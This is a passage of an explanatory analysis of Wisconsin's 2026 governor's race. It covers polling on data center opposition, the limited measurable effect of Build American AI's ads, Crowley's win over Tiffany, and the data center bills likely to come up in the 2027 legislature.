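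Even a clear fall in opposition would not have shown that the ads worked, because Trump's post defending data centers also came between the two surveys. Republican opposition fell by 7 points, more than in any other group, so loyal Republicans may have been following the president. But it had already dropped by 3 points from July to August, before the ads or the post, and Tiffany was telling the same voters that data centers would pave over family farms. All of these changes are uncertain because the subsamples for each party are smaller and have wider margins of error.

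The campaign could also have had an effect that the polls could not show, if it held opposition steady when opposition would otherwise have kept rising. To isolate the ads' effect, a researcher would need to know where and when they ran and compare similar areas that did and did not get them, ideally by interviewing the same people twice. The September survey also came only about three weeks after the announcement, and some respondents may never have seen an ad.

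Advertising did seem to affect what voters thought of Crowley. Franklin told Kremer that it had "dramatically increased" Crowley's unfavorable ratings among Republicans and hurt him with independents. But in an August survey, 38% of voters had not heard enough about Crowley to have an opinion of him, while nearly all had a view on data centers. Build American AI was trying to change opinions people already held, which is usually harder than shaping their first impression of a candidate.

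### The result

Crowley led Tiffany 54.8% to 45.2% with about 65% of the vote counted, according to Ross. Tiffany conceded that night (Jannene, 2026, *David Crowley Trumps Tom Tiffany, Wins Gubernatorial Race*). Crowley will be Wisconsin's first Black governor. He won even though Republicans spent $123.6 million on the race, nearly twice as much as his side.

Tiffany's attempt to make Crowley the data center candidate evidently failed. Marquette's last survey before the election, of 818 registered voters between 14 and 22 October, found that voters thought Crowley would do more than Tiffany about data centers. Crowley also led on health care costs and education, while Tiffany led on taxes (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%*). People often credit the candidate they already prefer, but Tiffany's lead on taxes suggests they didn't do so on every issue.

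Data centers probably did not decide the race. In August, 5% of voters named them as the most important issue and another 7% put them second, far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 43% put first and 19% second. Franklin called it a "real paradox" that so many people opposed data centers and so few voted on them, and was skeptical that the issue was pivotal. National polls in which over half of voters called data centers a major factor don't necessarily conflict with this, because a voter can consider several issues major but can name only one as the most important. Cost of living and data centers also overlap when the complaint is about electric bills, as it was in the Believe in Wisconsin ad.

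Trump, who had endorsed Tiffany, was a bigger problem for him. Trump's approval rating in Wisconsin was down to 37% in the October poll. The White House counted 30 appearances by the president in 20 states between 1 October and 1 November, including several trips to Kansas and Ohio, but he stayed away from Wisconsin.

### What could happen in 2027

What Crowley can do depends on the legislature. Before the election, an analysis cited in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Crowley leads Tiffany by four points in new head-to-head poll* rated the Assembly as leaning Republican and the state Senate as leaning Democratic. It listed three tossup Assembly districts that could give either party control of that chamber. Jannene wrote on election night that Democrats still had a chance of winning both chambers and the governorship.

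A ban on secrecy agreements looks like the easiest bill to pass under either party, since both nominees supported it and one has already been introduced. The industry lobbied against that bill and would probably do so again. Rules that make data centers pay for their own power also had support from both sides, although the Public Service Commission could achieve much of this through electricity rates without a new law.

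The tax break could lead to a more unusual fight, because Republicans created it, their nominee ran on repealing it, and Crowley, the Democrat who beat him, has promised only to review it. Wisconsin writes its two-year budget in 2027, which gives Crowley an early opportunity to propose changes. He has opposed a moratorium throughout and is unlikely to pursue one, so opponents who want to halt data centers will have better prospects with their city councils and county boards.
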